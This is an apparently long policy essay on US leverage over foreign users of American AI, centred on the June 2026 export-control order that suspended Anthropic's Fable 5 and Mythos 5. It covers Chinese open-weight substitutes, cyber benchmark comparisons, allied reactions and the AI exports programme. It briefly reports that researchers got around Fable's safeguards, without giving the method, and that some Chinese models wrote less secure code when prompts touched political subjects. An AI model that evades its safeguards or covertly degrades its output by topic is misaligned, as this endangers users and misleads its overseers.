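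An invented example shows how the two combine. A firm gains 100 a month from an American model, after paying a fee of 25, and would gain 70 from a substitute. The frontier premium is therefore 30 a month. Moving to the substitute costs 120. The American government then cuts the firm off for three months, and the firm moves to the substitute on the first day.

| Invented case | Premium lost in three months | Switching cost | Customer's loss | Supplier's lost fees |
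|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 90 | 120 | 210 | 75 |
| Backup ready | 90 | 20 | 110 | 75 |
| Backup ready, and substitute now worth 95 a month | 15 | 20 | 35 | 75 |

The number of users and the fees are the same in all three cases. In the first, the customer loses nearly three times as much as the supplier, and in the third, the supplier loses more than twice as much as the customer. If Washington offered to cancel the cut-off in exchange for the firm accepting a condition that would cost it 150, the unprepared firm should accept and the other two should refuse.

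The length of a cut-off also matters, because the firm pays the switching cost once but loses the premium every month. If the unprepared firm knew that access would return after one month, waiting would cost it 100 and switching would cost it 150. Waiting costs less than switching if the cut-off lasts no more than about seven weeks. With a backup ready, that limit falls to about nine days. A government can therefore interrupt service for much longer before customers without a backup leave.

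They may also stay away. If returning to the American model costs another 20, the firm whose substitute is worth 70 earns that back in less than a month. The firm whose substitute is worth 95 needs four months, and it may reasonably worry that another order will come before then. If it doesn't return, the supplier loses 25 a month for good.

The United States also weakens its leverage by using it. Suppose a backup saves a firm 100 each time it is cut off. If the firm puts the chance of a cut-off at 5 per cent a year, the backup is worth 5 a year, and hardly any firm would bother with one. At 50 per cent, it is worth 50. Each real cut-off makes customers raise their estimate of the risk, including customers who weren't cut off.

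Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, reach a similar result for whole countries. They let O stand for how open a country is to foreign AI, from 0 (cut off from the world) to 1. Openness brings benefits that grow ever more slowly, g ln(1 + kO), and exposure to risk that grows steadily, pO. If the government puts weight α on sovereignty and λ measures how much it minds risk, the best level of openness is where

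(1 − α)gk / (1 + kO) = λp.

The left side is the gain from a little more openness, and it shrinks as O grows. When a government becomes more worried about risk, λ rises and the best O falls. The model shows only the direction of the change, because nobody has measured g, k or p for a real country.

American officials decide whether to cut off foreign customers, but the developer loses the revenue. This makes cut-offs more likely than they would be if the developer had to agree. But American developers need the money. Woodward and Rogoyski write that most of them carry more debt relative to income than almost any other industry would tolerate. Losing one firm as a customer makes no difference to such a large company, but losing the banks and ministries of several countries would.

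A similar gap exists on the customer's side, where the Lyon hospital suffers the cut-off but the French government writes the rules. The government will change them only if enough hospitals and firms complain, or if its own agencies are affected. So wide use gives Washington leverage when the premium is large, backups are rare and the users have influence with their government. When good substitutes exist and customers have prepared, wide use mostly increases what the developers stand to lose from a cut-off.

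### How good the substitutes are

The most capable cheap substitutes are Chinese open-weight models. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested one of them, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking, and came out a week after the model's release, before its weights were public.

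ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards a working attack using each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent. GLM-5.2 from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), previously the best open-weight model at such work, scored 24 per cent. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The best American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

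In the other test, the models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so six and seven times.

American models therefore had a large advantage in July for anyone who wanted to find and exploit software flaws, including defenders who wanted to find them first. But the comparison overstates how useful those models are to ordinary customers, who get them with safeguards that the testers had switched off to measure the most the models could do. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that after a breach involving OpenAI's models, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its investigation because the guardrails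 on American models stopped them from helping.

The July results were also soon out of date. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. In October, however, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on its index of cyber skills. The index covers more kinds of task than the developer's comparison and is probably the better guide.

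Outside cyber security the estimates vary with the test:

- Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January on its general index, a gap about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.
- CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December.
- *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, put the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

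The last difference most likely arises because developers train on public test questions, intentionally or not. The LessWrong analysts suspect that the gap in real work is even larger. They also concede that private tests often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose technical faults can lower the scores. Taken together, the evidence suggests a lag of between four and ten months.

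How much a lag costs the user depends on the task. If a task needs only what the best models could do last winter, a six-month lag costs nothing. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared prices on cyber tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. The older Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro. On work like this, customers would be better off with the open-weight substitute even if nobody threatened to cut off their access to the American model.

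A bank searching its own systems for flaws is in a very different position. If attackers will have equally good tools in six months, a six-month lead may be most of what the bank is paying for. Washington's leverage is therefore concentrated in a few uses, most clearly cyber defence. Woodward and Rogoyski add that even this exposure lies mostly in the future, because most successful break-ins still result from basic security failings.

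Winter-Levy and his colleagues expect American leverage to grow if AI progress is fast and the premium on the best models is large, a scenario they call "Chokepoint World". This would require American developers to stop rivals from learning from their models' outputs, and export controls to keep holding back Chinese chips. The United States would then have the means and the motive to ration access to its best systems.

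Chinese models, the substitute for American ones, are also subject to their home government. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Beijing is moving towards a system in which developers release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones in China. In October China also proposed export controls on some AI technologies. A Chinese restriction would hurt customers slowly, because they could keep using the copies they had already downloaded, which would gradually fall behind newer models. Chinese models are therefore still an improvement for customers who want to be safe from sudden cut-offs.

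### American companies that chose Chinese models

American companies have the easiest access to American models and run the least risk of being cut off by Washington, so their choices are a good test of the premium. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a report on three companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The chairmen had demanded documents from all three companies and received briefings from them.

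Airbnb runs adapted versions of Qwen for customer support, on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash, the delivery company, had used 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a base from Moonshot AI. The public learned this only when an independent developer identified the base.

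The chairmen found that companies chose Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. The top American open-weight model came tenth in the ranking they consulted, behind six Chinese ones. For customer support and much coding, then, the advantage of American models was too small to keep even American firms using them. Three companies are a small sample, and the chairmen call them illustrative. The memorandum quotes Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who estimates that an American start-up using open-weight models has about an 80 per cent chance of using Chinese ones. This is one investor's estimate, and it excludes start-ups that use closed models.

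The chairmen infer from this use that dependence on Beijing is growing. They compare the models with the cheap network equipment from Huawei and ZTE that Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that their recommendations include a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive parts of critical infrastructure.

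The committees' own evidence on how hard it is to switch models is mixed. DoorDash said it might need up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system but could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. The old model would keep working during those six months. Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid the Chinese developers and had no contract that Beijing could order anyone to break. The committees also acknowledged that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of user data reaching China. Beijing therefore has neither of the powers Farrell and Newman describe, because it can't cut these companies off or watch them.

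The chairmen have a better case on a third kind of influence, the model's own behaviour. They cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. Every customer who downloads such a model gets the flaw too, and as the Cursor case shows, users may not know whose model they have. Singh and Sengupta raise the same concern about foreign models in general and ask whose values and languages a country takes on with them, a question an Indian teacher could ask about OpenAI's models as well as Alibaba's.

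The chairmen's warning about sudden cut-offs applies more strongly to closed American models than to the Chinese ones. A German company that would need six months to replace Claude has no copy to run in the meantime. A Bundestag committee could use much of the chairmen's argument against relying on American models, and would have a stronger case than they do.

### Whether dependence has changed any state's rules

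All of this is about what Washington could do. It is much harder to find a government that has changed a rule because it needed American models.

Canada's digital services tax was set at 3 per cent of the revenue that large digital companies, most of them American, earned from Canadian users, and it applied retroactively from 2022. The first payments were due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax and promised new tariffs. Two days later the Canadian government said it would withdraw the tax, and the talks resumed.

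Canada, which relies heavily on American technology, gave way on an American technology policy goal within days of a tariff threat. The United States was buying about three-quarters of Canada's goods exports, so officials in Ottawa had reason to be alarmed whether or not they thought about ChatGPT. Canada also relies on the United States for much of its defence and cloud computing, so even an official who worried about American AI would have had several other reasons to give way.

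Britain has a similar tax of 2 per cent and depends on much the same American models, yet it kept the tax when it made its own trade deal with Washington in May 2025. It sells a far smaller share of its exports to the United States. If reliance on American AI had been decisive, the two countries should have behaved more alike. Two cases are weak evidence, though, and the governments also differed in what else they could offer Washington.

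No published study isolates the effect of model use on any country's rules. A convincing study would need either countries that have similar trade and defence ties but differ in how easily they could replace American models, or a documented threat to withdraw models unless a particular law changed. The June order is not such a case, because its stated reason was cyber security, not a dispute over foreign legislation.

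## The June 2026 order cutting off foreign access to two Claude models

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, signed the order on 12 June 2026. Its terms bound one company and concerned only foreigners, but it led to all users, including Americans, losing access to two of Anthropic's models. The US government did not consult or warn its allies.

### From launch to return

Access to Anthropic's strongest models had been widening. According to Winter-Levy and his colleagues, the company announced around the start of June that governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries could use Mythos, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software. On 2 June President Trump issued an executive order creating a voluntary scheme for developers to work with the government on frontier models, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced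 AI Models* (2026).

On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use in hacking and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its cyber defence programme. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the US government, UK AISI and private testers had helped the company attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. Freifeld, reporting for Reuters, cites a person close to the company who said the government had approved the release.

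Any such approval lasted three days. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, had reported a way around some of the safeguards, and the government learned of it. One official said the administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Lutnick's letter reached the company at 5.21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. It required an individual licence before any foreign national could use either model and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic then switched both models off for all its customers.

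| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Any customer | Selected cyber-defence partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | American organisations on a government list |
| From 1 July | Any customer, with a stricter filter | The listed organisations, while other partners waited |

Lutnick's letter of 26 June let a list of organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 without a licence. The permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

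Officials ended the controls once Anthropic had made them several promises about security, as The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company promised officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and prompt warning of serious safeguard failures. It also offered staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a common industry standard. It had already trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but also stops more harmless programming requests than before. Programmers abroad therefore got back a slightly more restrictive model, on terms that Anthropic had settled with the US government.

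Access to Mythos 5 returned more slowly. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to more American and foreign partners. Nobody needed a licence any longer, so this coordination was formally voluntary. The European Commission was still negotiating for access to Mythos in July.

### How an export law reached a model on American servers

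The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian technology with military uses. The department usually has to consult the public before it changes its rules, but its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can act faster by sending a single company an "is-informed" letter, which immediately requires a licence for a particular export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that BIS had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

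Lutnick relied on two provisions. One, in the Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other, in the department's regulations, covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in listed countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the government had some factual basis for worrying about such services, but says that using this worry to require a licence for every foreigner in the world is unprecedented.

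In export law, a "foreign person" is roughly anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. If a company in California releases controlled technology to a Canadian engineer working there on a visa, the law treats this as an export to Canada, known as a "deemed export". The letter also covered exports to every destination, so it applied to an American in Paris as well as to the Canadian in California.

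It is doubtful that a foreign user receives an export by using Claude, since the weights stay on the developer's servers. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that the department did not already have that power. The Biden administration's short-lived diffusion rule covered model weights but not the use of a running model.

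Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, which is that access lets a foreign laboratory distil the model by training its own on the answers. Anthropic itself has often complained of this. But the regulations already address a similar risk in ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program does not count as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can, with effort, work backwards from it to the source code.

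Rozenshtein suggests that the order could also rest on the regulations' definition of technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. An answer that helped somebody build a cyberweapon might qualify. That theory would support a ban on certain answers more easily than a ban on the whole model. He finds the order legally plausible overall, while the Harvard essay calls its basis "novel and uncertain".

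No court has ruled on whether the order was legal, so there is no ruling to stop a later administration from using the same power. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

### Why Americans lost the models too

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. An internet address gives at best a user's rough location, and a credit card doesn't show whether its owner has a green card. Many requests don't come directly from a person. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a sales platform or a coding tool may pass a foreign employee's request to the model automatically. Anthropic faced penalties for every mistake and had no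 time to build a checking system, so it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone.

This may have suited the government. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that officials wanted the models withdrawn for all users and used export law because no other law would do it quickly. On this reading, the order singled out foreigners because export law always does. American regulators can recall a drug, but no statute gives them the same power over software. Emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is better suited to compelling production than to stopping it.

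The order was still a poor security filter. It applied to a French engineer protecting a hospital network but not to a criminal with an American passport. Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, made this criticism before arguing that the order had not been aimed at Europe.

His argument holds for the first two weeks, when nobody had the models. It is weaker after 26 June, when American infrastructure operators got Mythos 5 back but their counterparts in allied countries didn't. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality on 12 June, the order would have let Americans keep access while everyone else lost it, which is what European politicians said they feared. A developer that builds such a check will make a selective cut-off much easier.

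### The government's security grounds and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick's letter warned of an "unacceptable" risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models, according to Freifeld. Rozenshtein summarises a fuller account from David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown that users could get round Fable's safeguards, to a degree he compared to making a cyberweapon operable. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and imposed the control only after the company refused.

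Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. It said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that a standard this strict would stop every frontier developer from releasing anything, since no safeguard is perfect. The company later tested other models on the findings in Amazon's report. In one case Fable 5 had written code showing how a flaw could be exploited, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI. If that is right, a Chinese company was already offering everything in the report that the order kept from Chinese intelligence.

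Anthropic is a party to the dispute, though. It ran these tests itself and had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. The outside evidence favors Anthropic but doesn't settle the matter. More than eighty cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Christakis cites a *New York Times* report that some of the officials involved later thought the document that caused the alarm was misleading. But Anthropic did find something to fix, and the government may have seen evidence that it could not publish.

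The earlier quarrel over military uses of Claude makes the government's motives harder to judge. Pete Hegseth, whose department had blacklisted Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order. The administration reportedly had no plans to put export controls on other models with similar abilities, though it did restrict one of them by other means.

### The limits on GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day of the partial exemption for Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It had shown the government what the new models could do, officials had asked for a limited start, and OpenAI told them who the partners were. It called the limited release a short-term step towards wider availability, and Axios reports that the company considered such reviews unsustainable.

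Accounts differ on how much choice OpenAI had. Mayer Brown describes a request, while Winter-Levy and his colleagues write that the government "barred" a public release and appeared to have strong-armed the company. OpenAI had just watched a competitor lose its two best products, so it may have seen little difference between a request and an order. The government later lifted this restriction too. By 18 July the software developer Simon Willison was crediting competition from GPT-5.6, on his blog, with forcing Anthropic to keep Fable 5 in its subscription plans.

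The limits on GPT-5.6 applied to Americans and foreigners alike, so they were less offensive to allies than the order to Anthropic. They were also harder to contest, because a foreign bank can ask for a licence under an export control, or support a lawsuit against the control, but it cannot appeal against a request that a developer has agreed to.

### What allied governments said, and what they did

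French politicians from opposing parties reacted similarly. Jordan Bardella, on the far right, called for support for Mistral, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the left, spoke of a "digital colony" of the United States. A spokesman for the European Commission said the episode illustrated Europe's need for technological sovereignty and that measures should not discriminate against partners. On 15 June the French AI and Digital Council, a government advisory body, published a note, *Dependence Day?* (2026), which treated the order as another step towards making such cut-offs normal.

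The leaders of the G7 were meeting that week at Evian, in the French Alps, with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as guests at a working lunch. President Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials had recognised that frontier models could be dangerous, but criticised the order as "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). He also warned that American AI companies would lose value if their government could switch off access. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an international forum to agree on testing standards. Aidan Gomez, who runs Canada's Cohere, said the consensus at the lunch was that "we need something".

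The response to the order was modest. Macron appealed to Trump for access and promised more money for French AI. He had discussed options with Amodei and planned meetings with Meta and OpenAI, and he led talks on supplying the best models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The European Commission unveiled a package on technological sovereignty that month, but it did so before the order. As far as is publicly known, no ally threatened to withhold chipmaking equipment or restrict American companies. The only reported lawsuit came from an American firm.

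Nothing published shows that allied complaints decided the reversal, although access returned two weeks after the summit. Lutnick attributed it to a new evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted, and the first organisations to regain access were American. Washington also had a commercial reason to settle quickly, because a long ban could have damaged confidence in the whole American AI industry. Allied complaints may have added to that worry.

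There is also no good evidence yet that customers left. CEPA, a Washington institute that studies transatlantic relations, says that European and Asian buyers are now looking for "less erratic" suppliers. That is plausible, but buyers can look without switching. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it disappeared, and Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout. Woodward and Rogoyski report that some businesses had already built the new models into their work and had to stop mid-task. Most others could go back to what they had used the week before. A ministry that lost a model it had relied on for a year would have much more reason to switch suppliers.

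### Encryption and satellite navigation

Governments have restricted valuable technology before, and two American cases suggest how other countries respond over a longer period.

In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition. Americans could use it freely at home, but companies generally had to weaken the versions they sold abroad. The Netscape browser, for example, used 128-bit keys in the United States and 40-bit keys elsewhere. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough to try them all, and in 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke one in eight days using about 120 computers. Foreign customers had good reason to look for stronger encryption, and they could find it because academics published the methods and programmers shared the code. American software companies lobbied against the limits, and the government had largely dismantled them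 by 2000.

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that export controls work poorly on software that people can easily copy. This applies well to open-weight models but only partly to Fable 5. A competent programmer could write a good encryption program from a published paper, but nobody can rebuild a frontier model without the chips, the data and a lot of money. A ban on a closed model can therefore work as long as no good substitute exists.

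Satellite navigation is the closer parallel in one respect, because GPS is a service that the supplier can degrade or deny. Until May 2000 the United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal, causing errors of up to about 100 metres, and it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Russia revived its own system, China built one, and Europe built Galileo, even though most of the European countries involved were American allies and GPS was free. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars. They conclude that a state that depends on another's service never fully trusts a promise of access, even from a friend. European governments also wanted work for their space industry.

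European ministers approved the development of the Galileo navigation system in 2002, and its first services began in December 2016. It was still useful after fourteen years because finding a position is much the same task as before. A European frontier model that took half as long would be far out of date. But a country that only wants a fallback doesn't need a project like Galileo, because it can download an open-weight model now.

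William Reinsch, who ran American export controls in the 1990s, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls push foreign buyers towards alternatives and encourage other countries to develop them, while loose ones let the technology reach adversaries. He sees the same dilemma in many technologies, from night-vision equipment to communications satellites. He doesn't think there is a right level of control, and would rather the United States concentrated on staying ahead.

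### Preparing for another cut-off

Woodward and Rogoyski regard the order as a warning about a risk that ordinary planning had missed. Companies plan for a supplier failing, but here the supplier was still working and the law forbade it to serve them. Customers who used the models through big cloud platforms lost access at the same time, so a second cloud contract did not protect them. Britain also lost access, even though its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards.

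Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that important organisations use two independent suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese, and keep an open-weight model as a fallback. The weights should be kept on local machines, because a government can shut down a third-party hosting service as easily as the developer's own service. Running such a model costs less than training a frontier model, but Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national facility for such work would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. They point out that in a June 2026 memorandum, the president similarly told American security agencies to use diverse suppliers.

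A fallback doesn't give a country the best model, so they also want governments to negotiate for published criteria, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and some remedy when access ends. But a government that can restore access to one country at a time could ask each for something in return, such as limits on technological cooperation with China. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted conditions of this kind in its AI partnership with the United States.

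### The case for the order

A more favourable reading is that the system worked. After a credible report that a powerful model's safeguards could fail, the government stopped the release, the developer improved the safeguards, and the public had the model back in under three weeks. Christakis observes that European governments have long called for this kind of safety enforcement and would have been under pressure to act on a similar warning. Amodei had written only days earlier that the government should be able to block a dangerous model. If AI governance is to have force, it will sometimes take a product away from people who were using it lawfully.

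Woodward and Rogoyski answer the related objection that the June order was an aberration by arguing that governments tend to reuse a tool that has worked. They cite the new arrangements for reviewing models before release as a sign of a lasting pattern, and the GPT-5.6 limits support their view. But a regular review before release would be less disruptive than an emergency order afterwards, so more government involvement need not mean more sudden cut-offs.

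The favourable reading is persuasive about the power to stop a release, but much less so about how Washington used it. Amodei had asked for outside assessment and protection against arbitrary decisions. The letter of 12 June gave Anthropic no technical evidence to answer and set no standard that another developer could follow. CFR's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* attributes this to the lack of a comprehensive federal AI law, which leaves officials to improvise with statutes written for other purposes. The rest of the American government had little part in the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had gone through no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

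## The American AI export programme and the Pax Silica group

The June order interrupted the Trump administration's policy, in place since 2025, of trying to sell American AI to as many friendly countries as possible. The Biden administration had worried more about where the chips would end up.

### From rationing to selling

A week before it left office in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, an export control that sorted every country into three tiers. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Germany and Japan, could buy advanced chips almost freely. About two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy practically none. Every other country had a basic quota of roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100-class chips through 2027. Companies that met strict security conditions could get more, and a government could double its country's quota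 by reaching an agreement with Washington.

Officials wanted to keep most frontier training in the United States and allied countries, and to stop Chinese buyers from getting chips through third countries. But the rule gave Poland, a member of NATO and the European Union, a quota that neighbouring Germany didn't have. India, Israel and Singapore were in the same tier as Poland. No foreign government had a vote on its tier. The Commerce Department withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before most of it would have taken effect, and said the rule would have reduced dozens of countries to "second-tier status".

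On 23 July, President Trump signed Executive Order 14320 on exporting the American AI "technology stack". The law firm Baker Botts summarises the order's goals as advancing American leadership and making other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an export programme. Many chip sales still needed a licence, but officials now also had to find customers.

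The end of the quotas did not give other countries any more say. Under the diffusion rule, a country in the middle tier at least knew what it could buy. Now it has to negotiate, and the result depends on what it can offer. In November 2026 Qatar, which had been in that tier, reached an agreement allowing it to import "tens of billions of dollars" of advanced American chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Even at $50,000 a chip, $20 billion would buy 400,000, eight times the old basic quota. A country without Qatar's money may well have been better off with the quota.

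### What a company has to offer

The rules of the programme are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), a notice in the Federal Register. American companies form a consortium and propose a "full-stack" package, which has five layers:

1. hardware, including chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services
2. tools for collecting, preparing and labelling data
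3. AI models
4. security for the models and systems
5. applications for a particular use, such as health care or farming

A consortium has to cover all five, though a buyer may take only some of them.

One company, the "anchor member", submits the proposal and deals with the government. It must be American and have its main place of business in the United States, so the American subsidiary of a foreign group doesn't qualify. The largest supplier by value in each layer must belong to the consortium. Foreign companies may join, and local firms may install and maintain the system. Companies based in or controlled by a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China, may do neither.

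The hardware qualifies as American if at least 51 per cent of its value comes from manufacturing and related services in the United States. Most leading chips come from Taiwan, so some packages may fall short, but Commerce can still choose them. For a model to qualify, Americans must own and control at least 51 per cent of the company that holds the rights to it.

Suppose an American cloud company wants to sell hospitals a system built on a model from France's Mistral. If the model is open-weight, the company can offer the system in any country, as long as a qualifying American firm installs, adapts, secures and supports the model. If the model is closed, Mistral needs an exception as a "National Champion Enterprise". The Commerce Department grants these case by case, and only for packages sold in the foreign company's home country, so the cloud company could sell this system only in France.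 The programme excludes Alibaba's open-weight models, although Airbnb uses them in the United States.

The commerce secretary makes the final decision on each proposal after consulting the Departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science office. He considers whether the proposal follows the rules, serves the aims of the executive order, carries national-security risks and meets American cyber security standards or comparable ones. He uses no scoring formula and can weigh these factors differently for each proposal. Applicants must name a target market and their foreign competitors there. They have a better chance if American support could sway a buyer who might otherwise choose Chinese technology. Evidence of interest from buyers is optional, and the target country's government has no part in the decision.

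A successful consortium gets introductions to foreign officials, a place at official events, priority in the review of its export licences and referrals to federal lenders, but no guarantee of a licence, a loan or a sale. The buyer is not protected if Washington later restricts a model in the package. Companies were still preparing their proposals when Lutnick, whose department runs the programme, signed the June order.

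### The first 33 consortia

Companies had submitted 78 applications by the 30 June deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Commerce had intended to decide within 60 days of receiving a complete proposal, but did not announce its first choices until 16 November. It picked 33 consortia led by 19 companies, several of which lead more than one. IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) names Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake among the lead companies.

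Officials call these consortia a "menu", which American commercial diplomats will show to foreign governments and companies. A second route opened on 30 November for groups that form around a specific foreign deal. These groups need to supply only the layers the deal requires, which should make the programme more useful to smaller companies.

Supporters of the programme expect it to spread American rules as well as products. Its official aims, quoted by CyberScoop, include the worldwide adoption of American AI "technologies, standards, and governance models". William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, argued in *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) that continued American leadership in AI depends on exports to allies. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat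 China* adds that American standards for using and developing AI will spread with the technology.

This is plausible for cyber security. A ministry that buys an American cloud system will probably keep the system's security settings and train staff to use them, and in time those settings will become the ministry's standard. It is less clear what "governance model" the ministry would import, since the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. The ministry would mostly import the supplier's policies, which the supplier can change without asking it.

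Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not Too late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, had a more basic objection. Writing on 11 June, before Commerce had chosen anyone, they urged the administration to use the programme as economic statecraft and not to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. The list of winners gives some reason for concern that sales would have happened without the government's help. Foreign governments already know Microsoft and IBM well. Salesforce, another winner, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, according to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export ‘Super Intelligence’*.

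Officials could partly answer the objection by applying the preference for markets where the buyer might choose Chinese technology. The second route is more open to the objection because it starts with a deal that a company has already found. A sale to a government that had been about to sign with a Chinese supplier would be a good test, but it is too early to expect one.

### Three Pax Silica texts

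The export programme is entirely American, while Pax Silica is a group of governments led by the US State Department. Its members cooperate on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The name combines the Latin word for peace with silica, the raw material of silicon chips.

Seven countries signed Pax Silica's founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates took part in the first summit but signed later. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* lists Taiwan, the European Union, Canada and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) as guests. Qatar and the Emirates joined in January 2026 and India in February. Ten more countries signed around a second summit in June. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*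 (2026) counted 25 signatories by August, but Canada had still not joined.

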